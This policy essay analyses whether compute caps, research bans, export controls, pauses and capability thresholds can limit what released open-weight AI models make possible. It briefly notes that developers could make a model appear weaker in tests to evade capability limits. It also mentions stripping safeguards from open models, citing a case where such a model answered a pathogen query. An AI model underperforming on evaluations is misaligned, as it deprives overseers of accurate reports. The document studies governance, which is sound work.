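The R1 figure comes from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, which estimates the cost at about $1 million and the compute at roughly a fifth of what DeepSeek used for the base model. The other two come from The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, which gives 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP as the typical range in 2025. All three figures are rough, partly because developers don't agree on which stages count as reasoning training.

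R1's training used six times the compute that a limit of 10²³ FLOP would allow, while Nvidia's run would have been just about legal. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a million dollars, which at R1's price buys six times the permitted compute, and found only small gains in hacking. The limit therefore looks strict enough to prevent large gains with the methods of 2025 for a model whose developer has already trained it thoroughly.

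The compute limit is much less effective against models that learn from other models' outputs. Microsoft and Nvidia both relied heavily on training data produced by other AI systems, and Microsoft needed less than a thousandth of the permitted compute. MIRI's plan would leave the best closed models on sale, so a laboratory could distil them into a released model and raise the floor towards the frozen frontier without breaking the compute limit. To prevent this, an agreement would need a separate rule on distillation, which inspectors would have trouble enforcing against people with small clusters.

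Because MIRI's thresholds apply to each run separately, someone could also stay under them by splitting training into several runs. For example, a person with 16 H100s could train a released model for a week, stop just short of the approval threshold, and start again from the result. After ten weeks they would have used about 10²³ FLOP without needing approval. A treaty would have to count successive runs on the same weights together, which is easy to write into the text but hard to check on unmonitored machines.

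### Better tools and agent software

A training cap doesn't limit what people can attach to a model, such as an agent program, which lets the model work through a long task by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. If someone publishes a better agent program, everyone who has the weights can use it the same day, without any change to the weights.

Wallace and colleagues found that web access clearly helped gpt-oss answer biology questions but helped little in hacking puzzles. There, the model didn't try to search the web 74 per cent of the time, and what it found helped in only 4 per cent of cases. The researchers also had the model propose several next steps and choose the best one, which made little difference. None of the extra methods they tried in hacking raised its scores by more than four percentage points.

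OpenAI's team did not test every method that it says might have achieved more. One of these is to give one agent the overall plan and have it delegate parts of the work to other agents, which has improved results for other researchers. Better software might also partly correct many of gpt-oss's failures, such as losing track of time limits.

MIRI's draft is unclear about improvements that don't change a model's weights. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes such techniques, including prompting, but the commentary on its research ban includes advances in inference algorithms. The ban would be difficult to apply to agent software, because a program that helps a model keep notes or recover from errors is as useful to an accounting firm as to a hacker.

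### More computation per answer

A user can also let a model work for longer on each problem, or try again after a failure. AISI measured how much this helps in June 2026. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six closed models far more tokens than usual and let them submit as many answers as they liked:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
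|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because testers already allow many tokens there, so the increase in tokens was small. On HealthBench, however, the models gained almost nothing even with more than 600 times the usual number of tokens. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On a set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

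These figures somewhat overstate what a user would get. The researchers gave credit if any of a model's submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. In half of the runs outside hacking, they also told the model whether each answer was right, which nearly doubled the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. Someone asking for medical advice has no such feedback, though a hacker often does, because an attack on a test copy of a program either works or fails.

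The study didn't include open models, but its results for older and weaker closed ones are a useful guide. Extra computation can bring out what a model is capable of, but a weak model eventually stops benefiting from it. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving sooner than the newer ones. Wallace and colleagues found that having gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and taking the most common answer didn't raise its scores. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would risk discovery on a live system.

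The gain from letting a model use more tokens is available from the day a developer publishes the weights, so governments should measure the floor with generous token limits, or they will underestimate it from the start. After release, the practical floor rises mainly as computing gets cheaper and more people can afford long runs.

A training cap cannot stop users from improving a released model's results by spending more compute on inference, which may be more efficient than further training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord uses OpenAI's benchmark data to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more inference typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The inference compute needed is also modest. An attempt of 10 million tokens on DeepSeek-R1 takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, not counting the extra arithmetic for long texts,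 so the compute in one run at MIRI's post-training limit would cover about 135,000 attempts. However, users must spend the inference compute again on every new problem, whereas trained weights keep their improvement.

### New methods under a fixed cap

Over several years, better methods matter more than anything people can do with the methods of today. Researchers measure this algorithmic progress by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. If the yearly factor is g, then after t years a cap of C FLOP allows as much as a cap of

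C × gᵗ

would have allowed at the start.

Published estimates of g differ enormously. Scher and colleagues use 3 in their argument for the agreement. Epoch AI's estimate of December 2025 is about 6, and a MIRI researcher has suggested 16 to 60. The next table applies these rates to MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. It also includes the invented rate of 1.5 used earlier for a world with a research ban. The last column takes Epoch AI's speculative figure of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5:

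| Yearly factor | Gain over five years | What the cap then allows, in FLOP at the starting methods | Years until a run at the cap matches GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 10.3 |
| 3 | 243 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 |
| 6 | 7,776 | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 |
| 16 | 1 million | 1.0 × 10³⁰ | 1.5 |
| 60 | 778 million | 7.8 × 10³² | 1.0 |

Even at the lowest published rate, a legal training run would catch up with GPT-5 in under four years. The limit on further training would weaken too. If methods for reasoning training improved threefold a year, a run like R1's would fit under 10²³ FLOP after about 20 months.

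The highest rates cannot last for five years. If efficiency improved 60-fold a year, then after five years a single H100 could do in about one second what now takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Such rates may still describe a short period, but they are sensitive to which models are compared. Phi-4 was released five months after Llama 3.1-405B and used roughly one-fortieth of the compute. Treated as a trend, that would be an improvement of about 7,000 times a year, but it is more likely that Llama 3.1-405B was an inefficient model to compare with.

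Progress might also slow under an agreement. Researchers often need large training runs to find out whether a new method works, and the cap would forbid those. All the published rates come from years when companies kept increasing their spending on such experiments. A rate of 3 may therefore be too high for a world with a cap, even without a research ban, though nobody has been able to test this.

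Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts that a limit on training compute would not pause progress by itself, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Finke envisages governments raising the limit in steps once they have met agreed conditions. But if methods improve threefold a year, a fixed FLOP limit becomes three times looser every year, whether or not governments have met those conditions.

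### Why MIRI would restrict research

Governments could try to keep up by lowering the cap. At a threefold yearly improvement, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ within five years, which is less than MIRI's draft lets hobbyists use without permission. The largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to a fifteenth of one, which a gaming computer can match. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they want to slow the research behind the improvement instead.

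They also worry that a sudden advance could undermine the agreement with little warning. This could be a discovery that makes much better use of inference or fine-tuning, or a different approach to AI that needs far fewer chips. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own, or about two years of ordinary progress.

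The draft would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. An international body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

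The main objection to a research ban is that governments would have to police ideas, and might fail even if they were willing to. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and that a government could abuse the power to track researchers. They answer that an unrestricted race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more dangerously. That may justify a ban to someone who shares their fears, but it doesn't show that the ban would work.

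Released weights make such a ban harder to enforce. Inspectors might be able to monitor the staff of the top AI companies, but Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. With a strong open model, any of them can experiment with further training or agent software at home. The drafters concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

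Legal precedents for restricting private technical work are mixed. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as restricted from the moment someone creates it, even outside the government. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped a case against a magazine in 1979 before the Supreme Court could rule. The United States also used its arms export rules to restrict private work on cryptography, but stopped doing so in 1996.

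The longer an agreement has to last, the more it needs the research ban. After two years of threefold yearly progress, a run at MIRI's cap would be equivalent to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Legal new models would be catching up with the open models of April 2026, so the floor would have moved little. With sixfold yearly progress, the same run would be equivalent to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than half the estimate for GPT-5. A freeze of a year or two could probably do without a research ban if progress stayed near the lower rate, but a freeze meant to last decades would need one. Even a short freeze could fail if someone published another discovery as important as reasoning training, because everyone with the weights of a strong open model could use it at once.

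## Whether use of released weights can be cut back

Someone who has a model's weights still needs chips with enough memory to run it. Webster writes that people can do whatever they like with an open-weight model, provided they have the necessary computing power. The capability floor is permanent in that copies of the best released model will continue to exist. Whether a determined group can run one, and whether millions of people or automated agents can, depends on who owns chips, which companies offer hosting and what the law allows, and governments have some influence over all three.

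Two governments that can't erase a model might therefore still cut the number of people using it from millions to thousands. This would improve safety more if the danger comes from widespread use than if one person could cause the harm alone.

### What it takes to run one copy

MIRI's draft agreement would let groups own up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of fast memory, so the cluster has 1,280 GB. The memory that a model's weights occupy, in gigabytes, is

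billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

Developers often store weights at 8 bits each. Users can compress them to 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Fits in 1,280 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 671 GB | 336 GB | Yes, at both |
| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | Yes, at both |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | No |

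At 8 bits, a model with a trillion weights leaves 280 GB of the cluster's memory free for the data the chips must store about each conversation. At 4 bits, the cluster can hold two copies, each on eight chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips for one 4-bit copy would cost around $250,000. Nearly any government could afford that, and so could a well-funded criminal group.

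Kimi K3 would need at least 18 H100s just to hold its weights, based on the model size given in *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. At 4 bits per weight, these would fill 32 to 63 H100s. If developers publish models of that size, anyone running one on H100s will need a cluster that MIRI's draft would put under monitoring.

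One copy can serve many people at once, because the chips process their requests together. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its weights for each token, which takes 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, enough in theory for

(1.6 × 10¹⁶) ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁰) = 250,000 tokens a second.

Real clusters produce far fewer tokens than the theoretical figure, because the chips spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory. If this cluster reaches 2 per cent of that figure, it produces 5,000 tokens a second, or 432 million a day. The 2 per cent is a guess, and a skilled operator might get several times more.

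| Type of use | Tokens a day for each user | Users that 16 H100s could serve | H100s needed for a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who gets 20 answers a day, each of 1,000 tokens | 20,000 | 21,600 | about 740 |
| An agent that works all day at 50 tokens a second | 4.3 million | 100 | 160,000 |

A cluster that MIRI's draft would not regulate could thus serve the people of a small town or run a hundred busy agents. Running a million agents would take chips worth about $5 billion at 2025 prices. Even at five times the assumed speed, it would take 32,000 H100s, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre a third that size.

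Serving a million people who ask occasional questions would take only about 740 chips, few enough to hide. But a service with a million customers has to let them know it exists, so a government could find the service without finding the chips.

### Hosting sites, cloud companies and their customers

Many people who use open-weight models never download one, and instead send requests to a company that runs the model. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for about 61 per cent of the tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, and some of the Chinese models may be closed. Still, the figure suggests that a government could stop a lot of use by acting against a few companies, without touching any private copy.

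Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, bases an argument on this in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). He opposes a general ban on open models but wants to outlaw those that fail a safety assessment. He argues that to use an outlawed model, people would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft. American law applies to all of these. He expects outlawing dangerous models to drive them underground, where ordinary companies would find them as unattractive as stolen credit cards.

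MacCarthy overstates how much attackers depend on these companies. An attacker who already has the weights doesn't need Hugging Face, and one with $250,000 to spend on chips can run them without Amazon. MacCarthy is probably right about ordinary users. A small business that wants a model to answer customers' emails will choose a legal one, even if a banned one is slightly better.

A hosting site would also have to decide whether modified versions count as the outlawed model. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads, and about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face build on them, according to The National Law Review. If a government outlawed a model that popular, removing the original page would leave thousands of modified versions on the same site. Hugging Face could find many of them because their pages usually name the original model, but this would work only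 as long as people labelled them honestly.

Cloud companies know which models they sell as a service, but when they rent out chips, the customer chooses what to run and the provider may not know what it is. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report large AI training runs. The rule never took effect, and officials would have learned little about inference from it.

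*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), describes inference as difficult to monitor because inspectors would have to know about every copy of the model in use. It suggests keeping a model's weights inside one secure data centre and monitoring it closely. This might work for a closed model, but it is impossible for one that anyone can download.

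In 2026 American officials discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to the national security law publication Lawfare. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, predicted in July that the administration would certainly add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts American trade with listed organisations. He described the purpose as protecting investment in American models. A joint agreement with China would need a list based on what models can do, because Beijing would be unlikely to help enforce one based on nationality.

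Business customers respond to legal risk even without a ban. The National Law Review warns companies exposed to US export controls that how they use a Chinese model can itself risk violating those controls. Large companies have assets to lose and auditors to satisfy, so they would probably drop an outlawed model quickly. That would reduce total use considerably but stop very few attackers. As Amodei pointed out when he opposed a ban on Chinese models, attackers are unlikely to be running legitimate businesses.

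### What export controls can reach

In his 2026 Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the lawyer Joe Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He thinks export controls can still help, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

His opening example involves closed models, whose use can be restricted through the developer. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The department's letter went out at 5:21 p.m., and Fable 5 was offline that day, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional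 safeguards.

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the letter could still have shut down the company's own service, but other companies could have kept offering the model until they received their own letters.

In drafting rules for weights, the two governments have largely accepted this limit. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the largest closed models but left out open-weight models, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told ChinaTalk that the Trump administration isn't enforcing those controls.

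On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own controls on core technology, including weights, for models that pass certain thresholds. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, two trillion weights, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Press accounts differ on whether a model must also have been trained on data that Beijing classes as important. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the controls would not apply to technology already made public through open-source release (Global Times, *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*).

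China's proposal could therefore affect only future releases. Even then, the ministry promised automatic licences in cases involving open-source development, so exports could proceed once the company had registered them. This would give officials notice of some releases and a procedure they could later tighten, but it wouldn't by itself keep any weights private.

Registration of the listed technologies became compulsory immediately, while the ministry was still taking comments on the draft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the export list. It also points out that nobody has clearly settled what exporting a model means, since a model isn't a physical item that passes through customs.

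The two countries have so far taken opposite positions on whether foreigners' use of a hosted model counts as an export. The American letter treated foreigners' access to Anthropic's service as an export. The Chinese draft would not restrict access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, but it would count deploying a covered model overseas as an export. American clouds already offer Z.ai's models, so a Chinese licence could become another way to control hosting. An agreement to restrict a particular model would need both countries to use the same definition of an export. Otherwise, each could comply with its own rules while foreigners kept using the model.

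Export controls also do not restrict users in the country that imposes them. Just Security, a journal of law and policy, raises this objection and adds that developers would have to check who their users are, which would destroy the main advantage of open release. It expects the controls to stifle American innovation while doing little about foreign risks. The objection is convincing for models that are already public. Controls on an unpublished model could at least delay foreign access, but only if the developer also kept the weights private at home.

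### Chips and home computers

Every use of a model requires chips, so the supply of chips limits total use even when nobody knows who has the weights. Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret data centres. But a limit on chips would restrict harmless work along with dangerous work, and a hospital that needed chips to read scans would have to compete for them.

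Inside monitored data centres, inspectors could be more selective. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside each AI chip and could record the contents of the chip's memory. Inspectors could then compare the recording with the work the owner had declared. The device is meant to detect secret training, but it might also help show that a data centre wasn't running an outlawed model. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

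American policy has been adding to China's capacity. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that the decision to sell H200 chips to China helps Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term. They focus on training, but the same chips also run finished models. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory, enough to hold a trillion-weight model at 8 bits per weight. Governments can restrict future shipments much more easily than they can recover chips already sold, and Scher and colleagues warn that chips get harder to track the longer governments wait.

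This kind of control would not reach home computers. A graphics card with 32 GB of memory can hold at most 64 billion weights at 4 bits, so Kimi K2 is about sixteen times too large. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for such a card matched the frontier within a year. If that still holds, a good home computer in late 2026 can run a model that scores about as well on benchmarks as the best closed models of late 2025. Restrictions on servers would then delay general access to a given capability by only months.

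That delay would be much longer under an agreement that also stopped training. Kimi K2 won't shrink to fit a graphics card. The small models catch up because developers keep training new ones, often on the outputs of larger models. Without new models, people at home would have to wait for cheaper hardware. Suppose the price of the chips for one copy of Kimi K2 halves every two years, which is an invented rate. To fall from $250,000 to $2,000 would take

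2 × log₂(250,000 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 14 years.

Limits on training and releases therefore make limits on use last longer. If governments restricted servers but let developers keep publishing better small models, the restrictions would soon lose most of their effect.

### The people a ban would miss

Tony Peng, an AI reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers from using the models, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy replies that governments also ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images, even though some people break those laws.

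The comparison with guns is weak, because a gun can't be copied. Copyright enforcement is a closer comparison. It has pushed illegal copies of films away from mainstream sites without getting rid of them, which is roughly what MacCarthy expects for dangerous models. But while a film studio can tolerate a few thousand pirates, a government may be unable to tolerate a few thousand private copies of a model if a single copy can do serious harm.

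Some harms, such as holding millions of convincing conversations to commit fraud or using agents to probe every company in a country, require a large number of chips running continuously. Generating 5,000 tokens a second in total, 16 H100s could support about 43 hacking attempts a day at 10 million tokens each, the amount that AISI allowed its models on several benchmarks. That is enough to work on a few targets, but not to attack thousands at once. Restrictions on clouds and chips would make larger attacks much harder for anyone who didn't already own a data centre.

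The main counterargument concerns biology. An attacker who wanted 5,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would need the same cluster for only about 17 minutes. MacCarthy recounts that Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and that the model answered. MacCarthy doesn't report whether the answer was any good. But if a model could provide the knowledge an attacker lacked, screening DNA orders would do more than rules about hosting, which would hardly affect someone who had a copy and a suitable server.

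A ban would affect foreign intelligence services least, because they have their own computers and American or Chinese criminal law doesn't deter them. Peng's objection is also persuasive for organised groups that planned ahead and saved the file. It is less persuasive for people who might misuse a model on impulse if a website offered it, but who wouldn't buy a server or search criminal forums to get it. Nobody has measured how large that group is.

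The ban could also take models away from defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who used one to investigate the July break-in. Just Security notes that many governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to depend entirely on closed systems. An exemption for approved defenders would reduce the damage if officials could grant it quickly.

### What two governments could achieve together

MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach companies and servers abroad, and concludes that the United States needs China's cooperation. He thinks the two countries could cooperate on narrow technical dangers, as they already do against online scam centres. He would also require any model sold in the United States to pass an American safety review, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part.

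The largest cloud companies are nearly all American or Chinese, so a joint rule would cover much more than an American one. If both governments outlawed a model, they could have it removed from the main download sites and the big commercial clouds. Companies in both countries could no longer legally build products on it. People who still wanted it would have to find a copy they could trust and run it on their own chips or through a host in a third country. Most would probably settle for a legal model, particularly if one was nearly as good.

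Such a rule would work best soon after a release, before businesses depend on the model. It would also work better for very large models, because fewer people own the hardware to run them. Neither government could stop a group with a saved copy and a suitable server from using the model in private, or be sure that the other's security services had deleted their copies. If a few correct answers are enough to make a model dangerous, governments should assume from the day of its release that any capable adversary can get those answers.

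## What the floor does to pauses, caps and thresholds

Restrictions on chips and hosting can reduce how many people use a released model, but most proposals for limiting AI target models not yet released. These proposals range from a six-week delay at one company to a ceiling on superintelligence. All of them leave today's public weights in circulation. Some would stop working within months if open models kept improving, while others could remain effective for years.

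### A pause by one company or one country

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic may extend it. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

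At the recent pace, the frontier gains about 1.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in six weeks. It may lose less than that, because Anthropic's competitors can keep training. If every leading company had stopped for six weeks while open developers continued as usual, a four-month lag for open models would have shrunk to about two and a half months. A joint pause of four months would have let them catch up.

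The delay may do more to keep the floor down by making theft harder. If someone stole the best closed model and published its weights, the floor would immediately rise to the frontier, a rise that normally takes about six months. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. The blogger accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Independent evaluators inside the company could confirm the dates, but thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier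 Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised.

If the whole United States paused, open models would take longer to catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. It calls this close following "drafting", which includes distillation, copying methods that American companies have already shown to work, reading their research and stealing their secrets.

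If American companies stopped training, Chinese developers would probably catch up in six or seven months, or later if the Americans also withdrew their current models. Because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, the floor would probably reach the old American frontier soon afterwards.

ChinaTalk is more optimistic about a slowdown than these figures suggest, because it considers milder measures than a full stop. Suppose Chinese developers gain six months by learning from American models, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months. Chinese developers then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the American lead may hardly change. This is a good argument for a unilateral slowdown, but it applies less well to a stop, because Chinese developers would eventually catch up even if their own progress were slow.

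A joint pause would avoid much of this problem. Fudan University describes a proposal for leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, subject to verification. To keep the floor from rising, the pause would also have to include companies that trail the leaders. Otherwise, a developer six months behind could catch up during the pause and publish the weights of a model as good as the leaders'.

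### A compute cap joined to audits

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would allow large training runs only if auditors found the risk acceptable. The treaty would cover civilian and military models and need both the United States and China as members. National AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI, would set a compute threshold and test every model above it during development, with access to its internal workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government responsible would have to make the developer pause. Private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute those customers used.

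The treaty leaves the threshold to the institutes, and earlier suggestions differ by a factor of 100,000. The lowest comes from a treaty draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, and the highest from President Biden's executive order on AI and a vetoed California bill. The next table applies the main suggestions to the six open models listed earlier, from Llama 3.1-405B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | Open models above it |
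|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil's treaty draft | All six |
| 10²³ | Tolga Bilge's treaty draft | All six |
| 10²⁴ | Proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues | All except Phi-4 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act and the campaign group PauseAI | Only Llama 3.1-405B |
| 10²⁶ | Biden's order and the California bill | None |

If the treaty had used the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, its auditors would have examined Llama 3.1-405B but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is far more capable but used slightly less training compute than the threshold. A treaty meant to control the floor would need a threshold of about 10²⁴ FLOP or lower.

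It would also need a rule that nobody may publish weights before the final audit, because an order to pause comes too late for a model that people have already downloaded. AISI has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, so auditors would have to be stricter with open models, because nobody can correct a mistake after release. They should also test these models after removing the safeguards and training them further, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

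The main purpose of the security audits is to keep outsiders from getting the weights and stripping out the safeguards, but a developer that publishes its weights lets outsiders do both. Good security would still matter until release, because thieves could otherwise get the model before the auditors had finished.

It's less clear who would audit Chinese models. Scholefield and colleagues note that China had no official safety institute in early 2025, though five Chinese institutions together did similar work. Some tests require access that a government may grant only to its own institute, so the US and Chinese governments would have to trust each other's results.

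Any fixed threshold would go out of date as training methods improved. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. Open models would provide good evidence for these adjustments because anyone can test them. But the size of the adjustment depends heavily on which models are compared. Comparing Phi-4 with Llama 3.1-405B, probably an inefficient model, would have cut a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP too far, to about 2.5 × 10²³.

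### A capability threshold that triggers a halt

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a limit on compute. UA.News reports that he favours a law under which a regulator would set capability levels, and companies could not train or deploy a model that had reached one without suitable safeguards. An international agreement could apply the same idea by stopping all further development when any model reached a dangerous level.

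A closed model would probably reach that level first. If the halt applied only to the company that built it, open developers would reach the same level some months later, and anyone could then download a model as capable as the one the company was forbidden to sell. The halt therefore has to cover open developers before they catch up. Governments need time to confirm the test results, settle disputes and issue orders, so they may have to start this process before any model is dangerous.

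Let D be the time from the trigger to the moment when every developer has stopped, L the lag and r the yearly rise of the frontier in points. To stop open models short of the dangerous level, governments must set the trigger at least

r × (D − L)

points below it, with D and L in years. To stop closed models short of it as well, they need a margin of rD. At 15 points a year, with a response time of 12 months and a lag of four months, the margins are 10 and 15 points. If governments could act within four months, the lag alone would give them enough time to stop the open models.

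People could still improve a model after its release, so the capability threshold for publication should be lower than the one for closed development. Otherwise a developer could publish a model that scored just under the threshold and leave others to push it over with further training. Developers would also have reason to make a model look weaker in tests than it is. Finke lists the lack of definitions that resist such gaming as one of the main problems with capability limits.

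If the best open model is already above the threshold when governments sign, the halt amounts to a freeze, and they have no early warning left.

### A ceiling on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They worry that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

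Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. The proposal gives no figure for the first limit, names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalties (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

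OpenAI suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N).

Lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. This matters partly because models divide text into different tokens. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, so that the logarithms add up to −3,000 for both. If one divides the text into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their perplexities are e^2.5, or about 12.2, and e², or about 7.4. The second model looks much better although it isn't. An agreement could avoid this by requiring the sum to be divided by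 the number of characters in the text instead of the number of tokens.

Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate its perplexity, so governments could easily check whether an open model was under the ceiling. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, so reasoning training, better tools and extra computation could make an open model considerably more capable after its release while its perplexity stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI would also use other tests, which should reduce this problem.

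A ceiling on superintelligence would presumably stand well above today's public models, so it conflicts with the floor less than the other limits do. But raising the ceiling is reversible only while the models above the old level remain closed. If companies agree to raise it from 120 to 130 and someone publishes a model at 128, they can't return to 120, even if they find that the safeguards don't work. An agreement could therefore keep a lower ceiling for published weights and raise it only after closed models had run safely at the higher level for some time.

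Monitorability also protects people less once the weights are public, because someone running a downloaded copy may have no interest in monitoring its reasoning, even if that reasoning is easy to follow.

### A limit on deployment

A limit on deployment binds hosted services, whose developers handle every request, but not people who have already downloaded the weights.

Deployment limits can also apply inside an AI company. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. It may use the model for safety and security work immediately. Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly stronger model and lets a regulator extend the period considerably. He compares the rule to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction, according to UA.News.

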